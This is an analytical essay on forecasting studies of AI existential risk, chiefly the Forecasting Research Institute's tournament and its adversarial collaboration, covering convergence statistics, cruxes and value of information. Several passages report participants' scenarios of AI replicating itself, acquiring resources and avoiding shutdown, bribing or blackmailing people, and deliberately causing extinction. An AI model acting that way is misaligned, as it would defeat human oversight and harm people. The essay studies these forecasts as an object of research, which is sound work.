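By this measure, the AI experts closed 55% of the gap and the superforecasters closed −2%, meaning that they moved slightly away from the experts. On a logarithmic scale, where halving a forecast counts the same whether it starts at 6% or 0.6%, the shares are 28% and −11%. Because the scale makes a big difference, organizers should choose it before they see the results.

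Karger gave little weight to this narrowing. A standard test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if it treats the forecasts as independent, and forecasts from teammates are not independent. FRI also saw some convergence on AI extinction by 2050 and on extinction from any cause, but these questions overlap heavily with the one about 2100. With 59 questions, about three results would fall below 0.05 by chance even if nothing had changed.

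The news and the dropouts may also have contributed to the fall in the experts' median. Karger thought that the people who left would mostly not have changed their forecasts anyway, but this is hard to verify because they left. If the median fell while the experts were still in teams with only other experts, the superforecasters' arguments can't have caused it.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) described the overall result as "minimal convergence of beliefs". This is fair, because even on one of the few questions where the groups got closer, the experts still thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the forecasters did.

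### What a stable median can hide

A group's median can stay the same while nearly everyone changes their mind. In this made-up example, five people forecast a risk, and their discussion goes in one of two ways:

| Forecaster | Before | After a discussion that unites them | After a discussion that divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Ben | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Carla | 1% | 1% | 1% |
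| Dev | 4% | 1.5% | 10% |
| Eva | 10% | 2% | 40% |
| **Median** | **1%** | **1%** | **1%** |

Four of the five people changed their forecasts in both cases, so an organizer who reported only the medians would miss almost all of the change. Reporting the share of people who moved isn't enough either, because it was 80% both times. The spread of forecasts distinguishes the two discussions. The highest forecast was 100 times the lowest at the start, and afterwards it was 2.5 times the lowest in the united group and 4,000 times the lowest in the divided one.

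To report the share of people who moved, an organizer must decide what counts as moving. Someone who goes from 1% to 0.9% may just have rounded differently. An organizer could reasonably count only forecasts that at least double or halve, and report separately how many moved towards the other group and how many moved away. FRI found that few minds changed in the XPT, so the medians probably didn't hide much movement like Anna's or Eva's.

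Organizers should also report the spread of forecasts using the 25th and 75th percentiles rather than the standard deviation, which a few high numbers dominate when forecasts are very uneven. For example, the superforecasters' first forecasts of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 ranged from 0% to 21.9%.

A confidence interval around the median describes how much the median might change if FRI had recruited a different set of similar people, not how much the forecasters disagreed. Readers of FRI's announcement noticed that the superforecasters' 95% interval for extinction from any cause was surprisingly narrow, with an upper end only twice the lower one. Such an interval can be narrow because many people chose the same round number near the middle, even if others gave very different answers.

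### People who feared one danger tended to fear the others

Participants who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from pathogens and nuclear war. Karger suggested that people may have a general belief about how fragile the world is, for example about whether governments respond well to new dangers. The risks may also be connected: if AI makes it easier to design a pathogen, someone who expects rapid progress in AI should worry more about both. Or some people may be too gloomy and others too cheerful. Karger thought it impossible to distinguish this from a belief that the risks are linked.

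That seems too pessimistic, because organizers could test some of these explanations. They could ask participants to forecast nuclear war and pathogen risks assuming AI stops improving tomorrow. If the correlation stayed as strong, links through AI would explain little of it. One reader of the announcement suggested giving participants personality tests, and expected those most worried about AI to score higher on neuroticism.

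Forecasts may also differ because some people write 1% when they mean "very unlikely" and others write 0.001%. An organizer could check this by asking everyone about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, and seeing whether the people with the highest extinction forecasts overestimate those frequencies.

The correlation also means that several unchanged forecasts may reflect a single failure of persuasion. If a person's forecasts for AI, pathogens and nuclear war all come from one belief about how fragile the world is, a good argument about robotics will hardly change any of them.

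### People who predicted others well gave lower estimates

FRI also compared all participants with the fifth of each group who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. Within both groups, the better predictors gave lower estimates of risk. These are their medians for AI by 2100:

| | All superforecasters | Best-predicting superforecasters | All AI experts | Best-predicting AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
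| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

There is no evidence yet that people who predict others well are also better at forecasting events decades away, so their low estimates don't show that the true risk is low. Hadshar considers it plausible that these people are more accurate in general, in which case their estimates would deserve extra weight. Results on the short-run questions don't support the low estimates either, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-run risk.

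The samples are also very small. The top fifth included only five AI experts, so their median of 0.24% is one person's forecast. The superforecasters beat the experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just know each other's views.

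Scoring by squared distance could produce this pattern even among people with no skill. Suppose two participants assume that everyone shares their own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, which is 0.01% for one and 20% for the other. The medians they are trying to predict are 0.38% and 3%. Their total penalties are about 0.0009 and 0.067, so the second participant's is over 70 times as large. This happens because the medians are close to zero, so a guess can be much too high but only slightly too low. If the organizer compared logarithms instead, the second participant would get the better score. Analysts should therefore check whether the pattern holds on other scales before they treat it as evidence about the risk.

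The finding may be better evidence of how well people understood each other. Someone who still can't predict what the other side thinks after months of discussion probably hasn't understood its arguments, whether or not those arguments are right.

### Why the groups did not converge

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner responds to evidence. It uses odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

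New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose an expert at 6% and a superforecaster at 0.5% both accept evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The expert rises to 39% and the superforecaster to about 5%. Both have multiplied their odds by 10, but they still disagree. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, both would be above 98%. People who start far apart can therefore share all their evidence, reason perfectly and still disagree, unless the evidence is very strong.

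Other people's opinions can be evidence. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start with the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree, even if they have seen different evidence. If one says 6% and the other says 0.5%, each should consider what the other might know and adjust until they agree. The XPT's participants saw their teammates' forecasts and had a financial incentive to explain their own, but neither side adjusted much.

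Karger and colleagues argue in their 2025 journal paper that this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if they were "boundedly rational", because people with limited time and attention tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. The fear of an embarrassing score restrains this tendency on a question that resolves next year, but not on one about 2100, when nobody will be able to show them they were wrong.

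Two findings support this explanation. People who strongly believed in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

Neither finding settles the matter. A careful person who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable should also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. Karger made a similar point in the interview, saying that the start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people who expect very different futures can agree about the near term.

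The other finding may only reflect people's habit of treating their own opinion as a clue to other people's, which the Bayesian truth serum relies on. It is more damaging if people kept overestimating after reading their teammates' forecasts. Both findings also concern the worried side, but the theory should apply equally to sceptics. FRI could test the theory more directly with records of which explanations each person opened, to see whether people mostly read the ones they already agreed with.

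The participants may also have had good reasons to distrust each other's judgment. Karger recalled exchanges in which an expert cited Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replied that these were just one philosopher's opinion. The superforecasters had seen confident experts fail before, and the experts had reason to doubt outsiders who were new to the subject. If each side gives the other's forecast a tenth of the weight, averaging on a logarithmic scale, an expert at 6% moves to 4.7% and a superforecaster at 0.5% moves to 0.64%. People who update this way are taking the other side into account, but their results look almost the same as those of people who ignore it.

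An organizer could measure how much each group distrusts the other by showing participants the same argument with a randomly chosen label, "expert" or "superforecaster". If people find it less convincing with the other group's label, they are reacting to the source. Whether that is justified depends on how good the source's judgment is, which the experiment doesn't measure.

The arguments may also have been weak because nobody could check them. According to Hadshar, the teams argued about whether the trends behind recent AI progress would continue, whether people would hand critical systems over to AI, and whether an AI would bother to kill people in remote places. Karger saw people change their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten, but looking up a fact would settle few of these disputes. FRI tested several of the rival explanations in its 2023 study.

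Selection could also have affected the result. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong, so the XPT may have missed some of the people hardest to persuade.

### An audience that did move

In March 2026, an audience at Harvard University changed its forecasts after a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the survey results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing partly on objections collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

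Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. In the second survey, they also said how much they already knew about the arguments.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
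|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One audience member had heard nothing about the subject. People who knew more about it tended to change their estimates less (a correlation of −0.38). The groups had started with similar estimates, so starting near the top of the scale does not explain why the experts' estimates stayed put. People who knew only a little also gained the most confidence in their answers, an average of 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

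A median can exaggerate movement as well as hide it. In the overall results, the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The median moves in large jumps because people had only seven ranges to choose from.

This survey had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. Respondents had just listened to an advocate and may have felt that a higher number was expected, although the survey was anonymous. They had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median before the talk was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in a 2023 survey. Nobody asked them again a month later, when the effect might have worn off.

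The evidence about experts is especially thin. Only two of the ten changed their answers. Both lowered them, which would happen by chance one time in four if either direction were equally likely. It is safer to conclude that experts hardly changed their forecasts. They may have been stubborn, but they may also have heard the arguments before, and an ideal reasoner responds to an argument only the first time they hear it.

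This could also explain why the XPT's AI experts did not move further, but it doesn't explain the superforecasters' results. Many superforecasters knew less about AI than the experts did, so if unfamiliarity made people easy to persuade, their estimates should have risen. Instead, their median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Unlike the Harvard audience, they started out doubtful, heard both sides for months and had practice at resisting a good story, any of which might account for the difference. To find out which of these matters, an organizer could recruit superforecasters and members of the public, then give a random half of each group the same talk and the other half a talk on another subject.

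## Running a smaller adversarial collaboration to explain the gap

The XPT did not explain why months of argument had barely moved experts or superforecasters on AI, so FRI ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 to investigate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which FRI published in March 2024. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The researchers considered four explanations: the two sides had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they differed in ways that go beyond AI.

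### What FRI changed after the XPT

The XPT had 169 participants and 59 questions. For the new study, FRI wanted more time from a smaller, carefully chosen group. It had 22 participants focus on one central disagreement, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a practically permanent collapse) by 2100. The study is relevant to two criticisms of the XPT made in July 2023, after the study had ended. Scott Alexander doubted that people new to the subject could absorb it in a few months while also debating a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, an XPT participant, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

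The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the XPT. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and they had stood out for explaining their forecasts clearly and working well with others. FRI looked for 11 concerned participants first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, and then through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so both groups included good forecasters.

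The skeptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why this could be the most important century, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Both groups debated on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in when an exchange became combative.

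Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarize each other's views and then look for questions whose answers would change their minds. FRI moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. In the XPT, FRI had chosen the questions, but here the participants helped write them. Together they came up with about 250 ideas, from which FRI picked 33 for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for forecasts that took about an hour.

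FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some worked longer without pay. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Even 31 hours is a lot for one subject compared with the XPT, where a participant who divided 48 hours evenly among 15 questions would have spent about three hours on each.

However, the skeptics had much more exposure to the other side's case than the concerned group did. They had the extra reading and the expert sessions, and they put in more than twice as many hours. The study was therefore a good test of whether skeptics would become more worried if they learned more about AI risk, but a weaker test of whether concerned people would become less worried if they studied the skeptics' case equally hard.

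### How far the forecasts moved

These are the two groups' forecasts of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median rose but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. In percentage points, the concerned group closed 20% of the gap between the medians and the skeptics closed less than 0.1%. On a logarithmic scale, the concerned group closed 4% and the skeptics 3%. By the end, the concerned median was about 170 times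 the skeptics', down from 250 times.

Much of this movement had little to do with the debate. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave this as the reason. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, which accounts for more than half of the fall in the group's mean. A fourth had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability to an AI takeover that would not count as an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

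These explanations are only self-reports, and FRI had no comparison group that followed the same news without joining the debate. People may also be poor judges of what changes their minds. Concerned participants often said that specific AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but a few then lowered their forecasts substantially because policymakers were taking more interest. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this seems inconsistent.

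Adversarial collaborations rarely convert either side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked scholars whether their collaborations had shifted their beliefs or their adversary's. About 34% described a shift, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory had evolved a little. FRI's participants had no new data about 2100 to look at, so they had less chance of being surprised than scholars who can run an experiment together.

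### Effort and understanding

If the XPT's groups had kept disagreeing because they hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments, the second study should have narrowed the gap. It gave a small group far more time and help, and they still disagreed enormously.

To check whether the participants understood one another, FRI asked them in a final survey to list the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's list of skeptical arguments was close to the skeptics' own. Both included the arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is much harder than killing many people, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The skeptics also described the concerned case well, including how fast AI was improving and how hard it is to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, known as the alignment problem.

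A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This omission may not mean much, since Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making that claim in the survey, though others had made it in discussion. The skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to mention the argument for preparing for the worst even if it is improbable. Some skeptics may have thought the concerned group was unusually cautious, when many of its members believed a catastrophe was quite likely.

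Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some people still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against poor engagement and misunderstanding as explanations for the gap "moderate" in their summary but "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched, and a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. In a harder test, the organizer would mix skeptics' summaries of the concerned case with summaries by concerned people, hide the names, and ask other concerned people to identify the ones skeptics wrote. The organizer could then do the same with the skeptical case.

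### Expectations for 2030

If the disagreement were about the next few years, the two sides should agree about the risk once they assume that a particular event has happened. FRI therefore asked both sides how likely each near-term event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

The groups expected different things by 2030, but the differences were often irrelevant to their forecasts of the risk. For example, the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, and the median skeptic gave 10%. Yet learning whether this happened would not have changed the median person's forecast of an existential catastrophe in either group.

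A more important question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. If a group did reach that conclusion, the median skeptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1%, ten times higher than before, but the median concerned participant would still put it at 25%. Although this was one of the best questions in the study, FRI estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

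This is good evidence that no single question in the set explains most of the disagreement. It is weaker evidence that events before 2030 won't matter, for three reasons:

- A person's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect a greater than 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Almost any near-term question will therefore look unimportant to a skeptic beforehand.
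- FRI asked about one event at a time. Several alarming events together might change a skeptic's mind much more than any one of them.
- The two sides may picture different things when they read the same question. If an AI "resists being shut down", a concerned person might imagine it holding out against a government, while a skeptic might imagine a laboratory result that meets the definition on a technicality.

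FRI could reduce the last problem by describing a specific incident in detail and asking both sides how they would react to it.

### Expectations for later centuries

The skeptics did not think that AI would stop improving. Their median chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". (Some participants did not think that such a change would necessarily be bad.)

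FRI examined the skeptics' explanations and interviewed three of them to understand why they expected such capable AI by 2100 but thought it would take another 350 years to take over. They argued that the last few per cent of tasks might take a very long time, as with self-driving cars, and that AI would need much better robots to gain power in the physical world. They also thought AI might be too expensive to use widely, or that people might decide not to use it. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

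Concerned participants expected a much faster transition because AI as capable as a human researcher could speed up AI research. They also doubted that AI would need robots, since it could act through computer systems, or bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

A participant suggested the survey that asked about the broader cluster of bad outcomes over 1,000 years, from extinction to very low wellbeing. FRI also asked when these outcomes would happen, and the medians were:

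| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, but medians need not add up.) The table helps separate the effect of a broader definition from that of a later deadline. Counting more outcomes raised the skeptics' forecast from about 0.1% to 7.6% for this century, and extending the deadline by nine centuries raised it to 30%.

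Rosenberg and colleagues consider this substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks over longer periods and with a wider set of outcomes, but whether it shrinks depends on the measure. For outcomes before 2100, the broader definition reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts from 250 to less than 5 but slightly widens the gap, from 25 percentage points to 27. The gap falls to 10 points only over the full thousand years. Even then, about three quarters of the concerned group gave a higher chance of at least one of these outcomes than the median skeptic did. The skeptics' 30% may partly reflect their belief that nobody can say much about the year 3000.

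For this century, the groups disagreed most about whether AI would kill everyone without a human intending it. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would do so unintentionally. The skeptics gave 0.02% and 0.01%. The forecasts were much closer for extinction caused by people misusing AI, with the concerned group at 0.5% and the skeptics at 0.03%. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that misuse of AI would cause a large fall in human wellbeing.

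Much of the disagreement was about what an AI would want. Concerned participants thought that almost any goal would be easier to achieve with more resources and no interference, so a very capable AI might get rid of people even if it had nothing against them. Skeptics replied that only a small share of possible goals would benefit from human extinction, and that deception and violence have serious drawbacks. One skeptic, whom FRI calls Blake, pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. This is a good reply to the idea that AI would hate humans, but a weaker one to the worry that AI would use up what people need to live, since it could do that without hunting anyone.

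FRI also asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's forecasts ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 43%, while the skeptics' forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 11.2%, with a median of 2%. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make an existential catastrophe more likely and eight thought it would make one less likely, with people from both groups on each side. The other four thought it would make no difference. Some saw rapid growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI had arrived. Settling the popular argument about AI and growth would therefore do little to resolve the disagreement about risk.

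### Two ways of thinking about the future

FRI's remaining explanation is that the two groups start from different beliefs about how the world works.

The skeptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. New technology takes a long time to spread, old technology persists for longer than people predict, and societies react when something starts to hurt them. Many clever theories about the future have failed because the world was more complicated than the theory. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so the skeptics think anyone who says it will probably end this century needs extraordinary evidence. They don't consider a long chain of plausible steps enough, and would want to see AI systems do some of the dangerous things that theories of AI catastrophe predict.

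The concerned group points out that large mammals died out on most continents after humans spread around the world, and argues that AI far more capable than people would put humanity in the position of those mammals. It considers past rates of technological change a poor guide to a technology that can do its own research. The group also thinks the case for worry is simple: companies are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. In the group's view, the extraordinary claim is that humans would continue to do well alongside something much smarter than they are.

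A concerned participant, whom FRI calls Teshi, noticed that both sides multiply probabilities but begin at opposite ends. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. In a made-up example, suppose that extinction requires four independent failures, each with a 30% chance:

Risk = 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

Now suppose that survival requires four independent successes, each with a 90% chance:

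Risk = 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Neither set of numbers looks unreasonable, but one gives a risk over 40 times the other. Splitting a story into more steps tends to make its ending look less likely, whether the ending is good or bad. The steps are also rarely independent, since a society that fails to notice one danger may well miss the next. An organizer could ask everyone to calculate both the probability of extinction and the probability of survival. The two must add up to 100%, so anyone whose answers conflict would have to work out which list of steps was wrong.

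The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from FRI's reading of the discussions. Each group also said it would learn a lot if people who currently share its views changed their minds, but it cared less about whether the other side's experts changed theirs. That suggests the groups trust different people, but doesn't show why.

Readers of FRI's summary questioned whether the concerned group favours theory in general. One argued that FRI would first need to know whether these people also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that anyone who expects the future to break with the past has to rely on theory, because there is more precedent for the opposite view.

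In reply, a reader pointed out that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them. If such an argument doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records, that counts heavily against it. The objection is serious, but those people earned their records on questions where precedent is usually a good guide. They might be unusually good at rejecting bad theories and also slow to accept a rare correct one.

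Researchers could test this with other disputes in which theory and precedent suggest different answers and the correct one will be known within a few years. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether the same people trust theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast more accurately.

### Who took part and who chose them

Each group had only 11 people, so a few different recruits could have changed its median a lot. FRI also chose people who disagreed strongly and could defend their opinions, and they may be harder to persuade than an average expert or superforecaster. Their lack of movement therefore doesn't show how a less committed group would respond.

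Open Philanthropy had an unusually large role for a funder. Its staff recommended concerned participants and reading for the skeptics, and one of the expert sessions was with Open Philanthropy. Under the study's definitions, a panel of the funder's own researchers would judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. A more likely problem than dishonest forecasts is that the skeptics heard one community's version of the case for concern, which other people who worry about AI might have put differently. In a future study, each side could nominate some of its opponents, choosing the people whose arguments it found hardest to answer.

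Personality may have mattered too. The skeptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so FRI suggested that they were more conscientious. But they may simply have had more free time. To tell these explanations apart, FRI would need to give both groups a personality test and ask about their other commitments.

### A joint statement by two other camps

In April 2025, two widely read works described very different futures. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon transforms the world. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. That July, members of both camps attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

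*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the two camps agreed on. Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together, wrote the first draft, and Asterisk magazine published it in November 2025. Both sides thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still fail in 2029 at simple tasks such as booking a flight. They also agreed that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. Both supported some of the same policies, including independent safety audits and better protection for whistleblowers.

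The two groups disagreed about what comes later. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected humans to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least another 50 years. *AI 2027* predicted that automating AI research would lead to very rapid progress, while Kapoor and Narayanan thought the need for real-world feedback would slow it down.

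As in FRI's study, the long-term disagreement was much larger than the near-term one. But the statement is weaker evidence because it gives few probabilities. Two people can agree that something "might" happen even if one gives it a 10% chance and the other 90%. The statement's advantage is that one side accepted a clear test. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the "normal technology" view will have failed or stopped being useful.

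That test could take ten years. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also warns that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another, so more discussion may not help much. The two camps have instead started working together on measurements that could show sooner which future is coming.

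## Finding the near-term questions that would change minds

People who still disagree after weeks of discussion can at least say which events would change their minds. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's forecast on the main question. In its 2023 study, FRI asked the concerned group and the skeptics to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, and then measured how good those cruxes were.

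### Three forecasts and a consistency check

For each possible crux, FRI asked for three probabilities: that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, that the answer to the crux would be yes, and that AI would cause the catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then worked out the forecast for a "no" themselves, because a person's forecast today must equal the average of their possible later forecasts:

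Forecast today = P(yes) × forecast after yes + P(no) × forecast after no

Some sets of answers break this rule. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine someone who gives Alice a 10% chance of leaving a meeting by 5:30 and, if she does, a 50% chance of leaving work on time. Those two numbers imply at least a 5% chance that Alice leaves work on time, so the person can't consistently put that chance at 1%.

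FRI asked people to revise answers like these and dropped six sets that still didn't add up. It dropped another seven because they implied that a "no" would make the catastrophe certain or impossible, which looked like a mistake. The 13 dropped sets were only 2% of the 647. The test was lenient, though, because participants never gave the fourth number, and some might have disagreed with the one their answers implied. An organizer could ask for all four numbers and show people any mismatch.

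Applying the rule can also lead someone to change a forecast before anything happens. One skeptic, who had put the risk at 0.000001%, said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change this forecast, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic then realized that the forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

### Value of information

A crux is useful to someone if the answer could move their forecast a long way and they are unsure what the answer will be. Value of information (VOI) combines the two. FRI based it on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. For a forecast that moves from q to p, it is:

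D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is how much better a person should expect to score under the logarithmic rule by reporting p instead of q, if p is right. FRI's figures use logarithms to base 10. VOI is the average over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(yes) × D(forecast after yes, forecast today) + P(no) × D(forecast after no, forecast today)

The most informative question possible would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone whose forecast today is q, its VOI is:

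Maximum VOI = −[q × log q + (1 − q) × log(1 − q)]

The maximum VOI is 0.244 for a person whose forecast is 25% but only 0.0034 for a person at 0.1%, who is already nearly certain. FRI therefore also reports each VOI as a percentage of the maximum for the person's forecast, called "percent of max".

Raw VOI and VOI as a share of its maximum can rank the same changes in forecast differently. Rosenberg and colleagues say they used logarithms because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But D is about 0.00017 for the smaller move and 0.0015 for the larger one, so raw VOI is still higher for the larger move. The smaller move scores higher only after VOI is divided by its maximum, which gives 4.9% for the smaller move and 0.8% for the larger one.

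FRI gives two examples of a good crux:

| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast today | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of a yes | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum VOI | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Percent of max | 5.2% | 9.5% |

Both sets of forecasts average back to the starting point:

Concerned: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

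Skeptic: 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

A yes would be good news for the concerned participant and bad news for the skeptic. Both already expect a no, so a yes would change their forecasts more than a no would.

FRI chose these numbers to match its results. For each participant's best question, the median was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. So at least half of each group had a question that would resolve by 2030 and settle 5% to 10% of their uncertainty about 2100. That seems respectable for a seven-year wait, but FRI knew of no other study applying these measures to a live debate, so it had nothing to compare the results with.

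### What each group wanted to know

Participants had different favourites, so the group medians for any one question are lower. These are some of the highest, as a percentage of the maximum:

| What would have to happen by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| At least two major powers declare war on each other and stay at war for a year | 2.04% | 0% |
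| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that a technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether researchers were solving the alignment problem. If experts of its choosing agreed by 2030 on a solution that should work in principle, its median forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's forecast wouldn't change. Many skeptics doubted that anything could kill every human quickly, so they cared more about lethal technology, and about whether AI systems would try to gain power in practice.

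Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was about its own peers' forecasts. People may be deferring to their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they treat their peers' views as a summary of the evidence. If superforecasters as a group move from 0.4% to 5%, they have presumably seen something alarming, and a skeptic doesn't need to guess in advance what it will be. But the question isn't very useful to an organizer, who still doesn't know which events to watch.

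Several popular topics were worth nothing to the median person in either group. One question was whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants didn't see how this was relevant to the risk, and some pointed out that growth had exceeded 4% in the late 1990s without AI. Others thought such growth could be either good or bad news, as with the question about 15% growth.

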